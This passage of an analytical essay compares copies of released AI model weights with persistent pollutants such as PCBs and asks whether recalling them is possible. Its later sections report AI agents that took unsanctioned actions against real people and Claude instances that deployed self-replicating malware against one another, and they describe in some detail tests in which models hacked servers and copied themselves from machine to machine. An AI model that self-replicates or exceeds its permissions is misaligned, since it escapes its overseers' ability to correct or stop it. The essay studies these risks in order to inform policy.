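The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained what had prompted it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Officials could reasonably worry about this, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards.

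Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws were minor and already known. It ran the same tests on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked for the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

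Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but its claim about the other models is specific, and outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the claim is correct, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything the suspension denied them. The order was also poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners. As written, it would have let US citizens keep using Fable 5 with the weakness still in place.

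A better defence of the order is that officials didn't know on 12 June how extensive the jailbreak was. The suspension gave them time to find out, and Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent two weeks examining the report. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

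Officials could probably have learned most of this while Fable 5 kept running, so the order is hard to justify as a response to this particular finding. The order did little lasting damage, though, because the government could undo it. Customers lost nearly three weeks of use, and the new filter blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

### Withdrawals that failed

Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan, and Meta's list of approved researchers no longer covered everyone who had the weights. The company sent takedown requests, but the files kept circulating. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had a compressed version running on a laptop. In July, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone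 to download.

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. They had forgotten a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. This episode is evidence of how hard recall is, but not of harm, because the model missed the test rather than failing it.

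Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long, realistic conversations between several voices, in August 2025. The company disabled the code about two weeks later, after finding that people were using the model in ways it had not intended. It also removed the larger version of the model. The licence allowed anyone to share copies, and users soon put them back online.

A rough calculation shows why such withdrawals fail so quickly. Suppose that N people have downloaded a model and that each of them, independently, has a probability p of uploading it again. The chance that nobody does so is

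(1 − p)^N

If 1% of downloaders would upload the model again, the developer has an even chance of recalling it only if it acts before about 69 people have the files. After 1,000 downloads, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If 442,064 people hold a model and one in 100,000 of them would share it, the chance that nobody does is about 1.2%. These calculations assume that people decide independently, which they don't. News of a deletion probably makes some of them more eager to share, which would lower the odds further.

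### Recalling a model and recalling a capability

Recalling a model means disabling the copies of one set of weights, whereas recalling a capability would mean that nobody could still do what the model made possible, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw cheaply. After the US government recalled Fable 5 completely, people could still do some of what it had made possible.

The ability that triggered the order was already available in other models. One of the models that reproduced the Amazon results was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which usually publishes its models' weights. No American order could have switched off copies that people had already downloaded. Other American companies also still offered hosted models. By 23 June, while Mythos 5 was still suspended for everyone, OpenAI had released an improved security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Mythos 5 on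 key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that two security companies found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. Government testers ranked it lower, and by their results it was no replacement for Fable 5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

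The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay more carefully in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models. For each, the researchers looked for a hosted model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two releases.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen were suitable for a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

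The second test used simulated computer networks, in which a model had to plan and carry out a long attack without help. The main network, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | Open-weight model | Nearest hosted model | Lag |
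|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This summary describes the best open-weight model better than it describes both models, because the last row shows a longer lag. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the best hosted models for security work even then, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best hosted models on this test.

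The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers.

AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks and can't always tell why a model got stuck. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Bengio and colleagues cite a broader index of 39 benchmarks, on which the best open-weight models were about a year behind in 2025. That index covers an earlier period and many skills besides hacking, so the two estimates do not contradict each other.

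If the 4-to-7-month lag also applies to Fable 5, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A permanent ban on Fable 5 would then have kept those abilities out of downloadable models for a few months at most. AISI warns against assuming the lag will hold, because two hosted models made an unusually large jump in April 2026 and open-weight developers may take longer to match it.

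Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it in September. This shows that dangerous abilities have reached downloadable models, but measuring the current gap between downloadable and hosted models would require running the same test on a range of hosted models.

Even a few months can be valuable, because companies with access to the best hosted models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Attackers also need skill to make use of a model. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-written attack programs researchers had seen were not very good, although hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2.

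### What takedowns still achieve

Bengio and colleagues conclude that once weights are public there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The failed withdrawals of LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice support this. But the conclusion is about removing every copy, and some copies are much easier to remove than others.

Copies on Hugging Face, GitHub and the servers of large cloud companies are in known places, and the firms that run them generally obey the law. These copies are comparable to the stock of a chemical still in use. If all of these firms removed a model, people who rent access to it would lose it, as would those who don't know where else to find it. Bengio and colleagues think removal from the main sites is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Removal would do little to stop a determined criminal, who can use a torrent or may already have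 the files on a private disk.

Such removals are partial in practice, as with GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face. In early October 2026 the site took down a derivative whose name advertised that its safeguards had been removed for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had another GLM-5.3 derivative without safeguards on the site, available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. A different uploader offered one described as built for offensive cybersecurity, which its makers claimed to have tested on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one of the three.

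Its content policy partly explains the difference, since it forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without safeguards may have other purposes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply a model that answers questions. Security researchers, for instance, may need a model that will discuss attacks. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering everybody models with the safeguards already removed.

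Woodward's distinction is the best argument for takedowns, since they make misuse take more effort and skill. Nobody quoted on either side gives figures for how many people this deters. The effect is probably greatest for models that are hard to run or that few people have copied, and smallest for popular models with many compressed versions.

Removing models by name and description also has a weakness, because an uploader can choose a less revealing name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for research into tools that can trace where harmful models in circulation came from. Such tools might help investigators identify the model an attacker had used and help hosting sites recognise related models, but the attacker would still have a working copy.

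## Where the comparison between chemicals and model copies holds and where it fails

PCB oil in a river and a weight file on a private disk are alike in that their makers cannot get them back. Writers have compared AI with toxic substances since at least 2020, but mostly to raise concerns about harms that build up slowly or that nobody is checking for, rather than about the inability to recall a model. A hosted model can cause those harms as easily as an open-weight one.

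### Asbestos, plastic and forever chemicals

The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned in 2020 that AI in health care, if done badly, could turn out like asbestos, which American builders used for decades before its harm became apparent (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Zittrain (2022) explained his reasoning in *Intellectual Debt*.

People take on intellectual debt when they rely on an answer that works without knowing why it works. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, for example, but scientists could not explain how it worked until the late 20th century. Machine learning produces many more unexplained answers, and these can be wrong in unexpected ways. Students at MIT altered a photo of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's software classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain expects organisations to build machine learning into larger systems,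 "like the asbestos of yesteryear", and forget about it. He recommends keeping track of where it is used. Governments needed the same kind of record for PCBs, and many never completed one.

In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow uses "asbestos" to describe AI-written code that companies add to their systems without considering how it will fail. He expects people to spend generations removing it. Recalling the model that wrote the code would leave the code in place, as the suspension of Fable 5 did.

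The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* is mainly about cumulative harm and who measures it. A hiring program that always ranks certain candidates a little lower may do as much damage over the years as one that rejects a candidate outright, but the damage is less visible and no single applicant could prove it. Low doses of a toxic chemical pose the same difficulty, because researchers may find more disease in an exposed population without being able to tell which patients the chemical made ill.

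The essay recounts how US agencies in the 1970s reached very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences report known as the Red Book recommended that they assess how harmful a substance is separately from deciding what to do about it. The essay recommends the same separation for AI, where a developer's choice of tests can largely determine whether its model looks fit for release.

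This concern about measurement fits the history of PFAS well, since DuPont and 3M held test results that outsiders did not have. It applies less to open-weight models than to hosted ones, because anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 and test it, whereas outside researchers long could not buy the labelled PFOA they needed. Even with outside testing, there is some delay in identifying risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

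The essay also lists differences between chemicals and AI. One is that restricting a technology that produces text and images can restrict free expression, which is not an issue with industrial chemicals. Another is that the number of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a small change can make one much less safe. The second difference is weaker than it looks, because chemical companies also switch to slightly altered products, as DuPont did when it replaced PFOA with GenX.

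Other comparisons are mainly warnings about dependence. Information Matters' *Is AI the New Plastic* (2025) argues that people are again putting immediate usefulness ahead of long-term harm. Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), a podcast interview with Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont, warns that AI could become "irreversibly entangled" in society. Entanglement could make even a hosted model practically impossible to withdraw. The developer could still switch it off, but hospitals or banks that relied on it might find the disruption unbearable.

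### Number, dilution and decay

A kilogram of PCBs contains nearly two trillion trillion molecules. Copies of a model are far fewer, and each is on a device somebody owns. In this respect they are more like electrical transformers containing PCBs than like PCBs in a river. But an inspector can test a transformer standing in a yard, and may not be able to find or read a copy on an encrypted disk in a drawer.

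Chemicals also become less harmful as they spread out, except where food chains concentrate them again. A single PCB molecule does no measurable harm, and a lake with 99% less PCB in its water and mud will eventually have much cleaner fish. But if a takedown removes 99% of a model's copies, each remaining copy can still do everything the model could do, and its owner can make more. Partial clean-up therefore achieves much less for models than for chemicals, at least against people determined to find a copy.

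Weights do not break down either. Disks fail after some years, but the owner can copy the file to a new disk without losing anything. Doctorow points out that software wears out as the world around it changes. For example, older Unix systems that store the time as a 32-bit number will stop keeping correct time in 2038. A weight file also needs a program that works on current machines, but one volunteer can update that program for everybody, so a popular model will probably stay usable for as long as people want it.

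A model's safeguards are easier to remove than its abilities. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, using less than $200 of computing. The altered model is somewhat like DDE, because tests on the original don't fully describe it. Unlike DDT, which turns into DDE on its own, a model changes only when someone decides to alter it.

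### How copies multiply

The stock S of a chemical follows dS/dt = E − kS, where E is the emission rate and k the loss rate. Once emissions stop, only the loss term remains, so the stock can only shrink unless other chemicals are still turning into this one.

Copies follow a different equation, because people can make new ones from those that already exist:

dN/dt = (c − d) × N

Here N is the number of copies, c is how many new copies people make per existing copy each month, and d is the fraction they delete each month. The developer's own releases would add a term like E. If c is larger than d, N grows even without further releases, and even after the developer has deleted the original.

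Suppose that c is 0.3 and d is 0.2. The number of copies then grows at a rate of 0.1 a month and doubles about every seven months. A takedown removes 99% of 10,000 copies and leaves 100. The time t it takes to get back to 10,000 is given by

100 × e^(0.1t) = 10,000, so t = ln(100) / 0.1 ≈ 46 months

Removing 99% of 10,000 kilograms of a chemical would have a lasting effect. With no new emissions and a half-life of five years, the remaining 100 kilograms would fall to about 59 over the same 46 months.

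The more copies a takedown removes, the longer their number takes to recover, and if very few remain, they may all disappear by chance. If owners copy and delete at random and independently, the chance that all n remaining copies eventually disappear is (d / c)^n, which here is (2/3)^n.

| Share removed | Copies left | Months until the expected number is 10,000 again | Chance that all copies die out |
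|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 23 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 100 | 46 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 10 | 69 | 1.7% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 92 | 67% |

Even the takedown that leaves 100 copies delays the spread by nearly four years. The equation predicts 10,000 copies after 46 months with the takedown, compared with a million without it.

The rates in this example are invented, and real ones would not stay constant. A single public copy can serve thousands of people within days, so a model that many people want could recover much faster than the equation predicts, as LLaMA did after its leak. Growth would also slow once most people who wanted the model had it. Any estimate of d is largely guesswork because nobody can count deletions on private disks, although Hugging Face can count downloads.

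### When deletion wins

Copies become rarer when people delete them faster than they make them. Suppose interest in an old model fades, and the copying rate c falls from 0.3 to 0.05 while the deletion rate d stays at 0.2. The number of copies then halves about every five months, and 10,000 copies become 100 in about 31 months without any takedown.

Authorities could also try to raise d permanently. If hosting sites and cloud companies kept removing copies, so that d rose from 0.2 to 0.4 while c stayed at 0.3, the number of copies would halve about every seven months. Continued removal can therefore keep the number falling, which a single large takedown cannot do. But it would have to reach private disks as well as public sites, and last for as long as people wanted the model.

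Neither a persistent chemical nor a released model is certain to disappear completely. If 1% of the 10,000 owners are collectors who never delete anything, about 100 copies of the model will remain however far interest falls, and copying can start again if interest returns. DDT trapped in soil pores lingers in a similar way.

### Hardware as a point of control

PCBs harm a killer whale simply by being in its body, whereas a weight file can harm someone only after a person or another running model loads it onto suitable hardware and gives it a task. Governments can therefore try to control the hardware even when they cannot find the file, but they have no comparable option for a chemical that has already dispersed.

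The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs more than $25,000, so holding the model in memory would take 18 of them and cost at least $450,000. Demand for such chips also continues to exceed supply, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

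Someone who can't afford 18 chips can rent them by the hour, so the price is a weak barrier and the rental company is a more useful point of control. The company could refuse suspicious customers, but it would need to know something about what they were running, and many lawful customers rent their own machines to keep that private.

Chips also follow the chemical equation rather than the copying equation. They cannot be duplicated like files, so if factories stopped supplying a group of buyers, that group's stock could only shrink as old chips failed. If half of the chips failed within five years, stopping sales would halve the stock in that time, whereas stopping the release of a model might not reduce the number of copies at all.

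Hardware control works much less well for smaller models. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) notes that gaming cards cost about $2,000, are sold in ordinary shops and need no special building. The best have 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of nearly 64 billion weights at 4 bits each. That is only about 2% of the size of Kimi K3, but small models have improved quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap could be somewhat longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests.

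Restricting gaming cards would affect millions of people who only want to play games and would do nothing about cards already sold. Hardware controls can therefore limit who runs the largest models and how many copies they run at once, but they probably can't keep a given ability away from ordinary buyers for much more than a year if small models keep improving at the 2025 rate.

### What happens when a model becomes outdated

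Users move from old models to new ones without any takedown. Many owners of a 700-gigabyte model will delete it to free up space once they have a better one. By contrast, replacing a chemical does not remove it from the environment. GenX replaced PFOA in DuPont's factories, but the PFOA already in rivers stayed there.

In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, Doctorow predicts that when investment in AI collapses, most models will disappear because the data centres will cost too much to keep running. That could well happen to hosted models, which need a company to run them, but an open-weight model can survive if just a few people keep the file.

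Whether an outdated model is still dangerous depends on how someone wants to use it. Hacking gets harder as defenders improve, so a model from 2026 will probably do badly against software that people have repaired with the help of models from 2031. Other kinds of misuse meet less resistance. A model that can give usable instructions for making a poison will still give them in ten years, and the poison will be just as toxic.

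Falling costs work in the opposite direction. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If that continued, a $1,000 task would cost $100 after two years and $10 after four. But some of the fall probably came from newer models that do the same work with less computing, so the cost of running a particular old model may fall more slowly.

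Deleting an old model will therefore usually prevent little, because anyone who wants its abilities can get them more cheaply from a newer one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best hosted ones on Epoch AI's general index, so replacements arrive quickly. If developers stopped publishing the weights of stronger models, however, the last powerful open-weight model would remain the best one that people could run without safeguards, and more people could run it as hardware became cheaper.

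### Benefits and defences

PCBs in a river no longer insulate anything, so removing them deprives nobody of a useful product. A complete recall of a model, however, would take a working tool away from lawful users, and many of them would resist it. Toh and Jain, who oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models, acknowledge that open weights let people adapt models to neglected languages and let outsiders audit them. AISI adds that some of its own safety research requires access to weights.

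People can also defend themselves against some uses of a model while copies remain in circulation. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix it once and send the fix to every user at almost no cost, because fixes are as easy to copy as model weights. Water companies can filter PFAS out of drinking water, but they have to keep filtering every litre.

AI can help with these repairs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July describes a sharp rise in reports of software flaws after the release of Claude Mythos and treats the rise as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. Each report gives the software's maker a chance to fix the flaw, but the rise does not show how many fixes reached users in time.

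Timing matters because a repair can also reveal the flaw. Mozilla publishes some Firefox security fixes in the browser's source code before it sends the update to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from a victim. Mozilla could reduce this danger by shortening the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, without recalling any copies of GLM-5.3.

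Open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, which also gives defenders some time. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. That is enough time to patch a browser, but often not enough to replace old hospital equipment that no longer receives updates. Scams and fake intimate images have no equivalent of a software patch, so defenders have to rely more on the police, the courts and the companies that host the material.

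### Which chemical lessons carry over

| Lesson from PCBs, DDT and PFAS | Does it apply to copied models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ending supply does not retrieve what people have already released | Yes | Downloaded copies keep working after the developer deletes the original |
| Recall becomes harder with every year of delay | Yes, often more so | Copies can multiply after the developer stops supplying them |
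| Producers may know about harm long before the public does | Yes for hosted models, less for open-weight ones | Outsiders can test weights that anyone may download |
| A close substitute may repeat the harm | Yes | Newer open-weight models usually have more of the same abilities |
| Exposure can fall while the released stock remains | Yes, for some harms | Software repairs protect users even if attackers keep their copies |
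| The stock shrinks once releases stop | Only if people delete copies faster than they make them | Each copy can be the source of others |
| Removing most of the stock removes most of the harm | No, except for casual misuse | One remaining copy can do everything the model could do |
| Released material does harm without anyone's help | Generally no | Someone normally has to run the model on suitable hardware |
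| Nobody loses anything when dispersed material disappears | No | Lawful users would lose a tool they rely on |

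## Whether escaping human control requires agency

A weight file on a disk has no more agency than a drum of PCB oil, yet its developer may already be unable to get it back. The chemical record suggests a general argument about such cases:

1. To recall a product, people have to find each unit, reach it and neutralise it.
2. If the units are numerous, dispersed and durable enough, people cannot do this for all of them within a useful time and at a cost anyone will bear.
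3. A thing can be numerous, dispersed and durable without having a goal.
4. So a thing can get beyond recall without agency.

Failure at any one of the three tasks is enough to defeat a recall.

| Task | Where it fails for chemicals | Where it fails for model copies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | PCBs in old sealant that no inventory lists | A copy on a private disk |
| Reaching | DDT in mud 900 metres down off Los Angeles | A server in a country that will not cooperate |
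| Neutralising | PCBs in the blubber of a living killer whale | Rarely fails, because deleting a file is easy |

People do not always have to find each unit themselves to remove it. Soil bacteria, for example, break down atrazine without the farmer having to locate it. Nothing comparable removes PCBs from the sea or copies of a released model from private disks.

A single true example is enough to show that escaping human control does not require agency, though agency may still make a difference. PCBs in the sea are such an example, so critics do better to question whether "escape" and "control" are the right words for what happened.

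### People made and sold the chemicals

PCBs got into the sea because Monsanto sold them, factories discharged them, and governments allowed both for decades. On one view, human agency fully explains the contamination, and describing it as an escape merely excuses the people responsible.

The objection is correct about how PCBs got into the environment, but it doesn't explain why they remain there. If everybody who ever made, bought or regulated PCBs agreed tomorrow to get them back, they could empty the remaining transformers within a few years, but the PCBs in the ocean would still be there. The objection does show that people were responsible and had time to act, since every tonne passed through the hands of somebody who could have contained it before it dispersed.

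The objection is much stronger for AI models. The leaked LLaMA files kept circulating because people kept sharing them. If everyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 decided to delete it, nearly all the copies could be gone in a day. A downloaded model has escaped its developer's control, and perhaps its government's, but unlike PCBs in the sea, each copy is still under the control of whoever holds it.

### The chemicals are predictable

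PCBs and PFAS follow known laws. A chemist can use a compound's half-life and partition coefficients to estimate how much of it will end up in Arctic soil or in a seal. One could therefore say that only the effects are outside human control, since the chemicals themselves behave as expected.

Being able to predict a process does not mean people can control it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot postpone it. For PCBs, the predictions also came late. Wania and Mackay published their account of global distillation in 1993, 64 years after industrial production of PCBs began.

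People can live more safely with something they cannot control if it keeps behaving the same way after they take precautions. A water company can rely on its carbon filters to capture PFOS next year as they did this year, because PFOS cannot adapt to get past them.

### Nothing resisted correction

Some people would call something "out of control" only if it resists correction, as a bolting horse or a mutinous crew does. PCBs don't do this, so by this standard people never lost control of them and only caused pollution too widespread to clean up.

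In ordinary usage, people can lose control of something that has no agency. A driver can lose control of a car on ice because the steering no longer has any effect. People can lose control of a thing either because it counteracts what they do or because nothing they do affects it.

The narrower definition does identify a real difference. An inert substance does not resist removal, so the work of removing it adds up, as it did when General Electric dredged 140 tonnes of PCBs from the Hudson. But an opponent may undo the work or learn from it.

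Even resistance doesn't require agency. The *Anopheles funestus* mosquitoes that returned to KwaZulu-Natal survived the new pyrethroid insecticide without planning to, because pyrethroids had killed susceptible mosquitoes and left resistant ones to breed. If only resistance counts as loss of control, people can still lose control of things that have no goals.

### A cactus and two computer worms

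Mosquitoes can do this because they reproduce, which PCBs cannot. Invasive species and computer worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to another) show how much harder self-copying makes things to control, even when they have little or no agency.

Settlers brought prickly pear cactus to Australia, where landowners planted it as hedging. By the mid-1920s it covered about 24 million hectares. A broken-off pad can take root, so chopping the plants up often produced more of them. From 1926 the authorities released an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus, and within about seven years the caterpillars had destroyed most of the infestation. The moths found and reached plants that people could not. The moth later arrived in Florida, where it threatens native cacti and nobody has managed to remove it.

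On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm onto the internet. The worm usually checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven, in case an administrator had set the computer to falsely report a copy. Copies accumulated and severely slowed the computers. The worm is commonly said to have infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, but that figure is a rough guess.

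Administrators removed the worm within days. In the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja (2024) attribute this to the network's small size and the experts who ran its equipment. Morris wrote the one-in-seven rule because he anticipated a countermeasure, but his program could not have devised another trick if that one had failed.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it exploited. It infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet registries blocked the addresses where it would look for instructions, and its creators responded with a version that chose among 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250. The defenders largely kept the creators from using the infected computers but could not remove the worm from them. Microsoft still found Conficker on 1.7 million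 computers in the last quarter of 2011.

Both worms copied themselves, but neither had a goal. Conficker lasted longer mainly because it reached far more machines, and many of their owners never installed the patch. People adapted it by writing new versions.

Agency can also exist without self-copying. In July 2026 the UK's AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with AI agents, models that can carry out tasks by themselves. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Its *Incident Report* describes how an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. The agents were running on AISI's own research systems, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

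| | Copies itself | Has agency | Can people get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs in the sea | No | No | No |
| Prickly pear in Australia | Yes | No | Mostly, with the help of a moth |
| Morris worm | Yes | No | Yes, within days |
| Conficker | Yes | No | Not completely |
| Popular model file that nobody is running | No, people copy it | No | No |
| AI agent on its operator's computers | Not normally | To some degree | Yes |

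Agency and self-replication can occur together. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model worked on shared software with competing objectives and deployed malware against one another. The malware copied itself, but Claude's own weights did not spread.

### What agency would add

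The table needs the qualifier "to some degree" because agency varies in degree. Zittrain describes three dimensions of it: how far a system works out its own steps towards a general goal, how far it can act outside the setting where its user put it, and how long it keeps going unattended. Only the first corresponds to agency as the capacity to choose actions and change them. PCBs persist unattended for decades, and the Morris worm both ran unattended and acted well outside the machine where Morris started it, so people can lose control through the second and third dimensions alone.

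Agency would help with four things that matter to recall:

| | Without agency | With agency |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new hosts | Morris's worm tried the few methods he had written into it | Investigates an unfamiliar machine and works out a way in |
| Avoiding deletion | A broken cactus pad takes root | Notices a search and moves or hides |
| Adapting to countermeasures | Resistant mosquitoes breed over years, or a worm's authors write a new version | Changes method during the same attempt |
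| Acquiring resources | A cactus takes up the land and water around it | Obtains money or computing power in order to continue |

PFOS is manageable because it is predictable, and each entry in the last column makes a model less predictable. The copying equation also changes, because a model that copied itself would not need anyone to want a copy, and one that hid well would lower the deletion rate.

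Safeguards that work on things without goals may fail on AI agents. Every packet of data on the internet carries a limit on how many times machines may pass it along, and machines discard any packet that reaches its limit. Zittrain suggests a similar limit on the number of steps an AI agent may take before a person has to restart it. Unlike a packet, an agent that could modify its own software might be able to rewrite its limit, unless other machines enforced it.

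### What tests of self-replication have found

AISI built *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), an early set of tests for self-replication, which it split into obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing them on other computers and staying there. Five leading models attempted 86 tasks. They could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but were improving quickly.

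The tests covered each part of replication separately. AISI points out that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them. By late 2025, AISI had reported progress on several of the skills, but only in controlled, simplified settings.

In May 2026 researchers at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Their results differ depending on whether refusals count as failures:

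| Model | Weights copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

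Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight, replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT models are hosted and had no access to their own weights, so the 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 could install a different model. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the rates for Claude are probably out of date.

In a longer run, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine with a single instruction. It installed a copy of itself on a second machine, that copy installed another on a third, and the third copy installed one on a fourth. The machines were on three continents, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. The researchers then stopped it.

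These targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had a planted weakness and no other defences, and the researchers told the model which machine to attack. A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody deletes it. At a success rate of one in three, each copy would have to attack more than three machines that are reachable, badly protected and fitted with powerful chips. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

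Anthropic researchers then asked whether a model could run without powerful chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe running a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. According to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), the model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

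A separate test started with an AI worm on one of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Models small enough to run on cheap devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate from past progress that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026.

They expect such a worm to double its numbers every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single infected device would become a million in about two months if vulnerable devices never ran out and nobody removed the worm. Unlike mosquitoes, small models can also pass on what they learn, and they improved when they left notes for later copies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation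 to as much as 84% in later ones.

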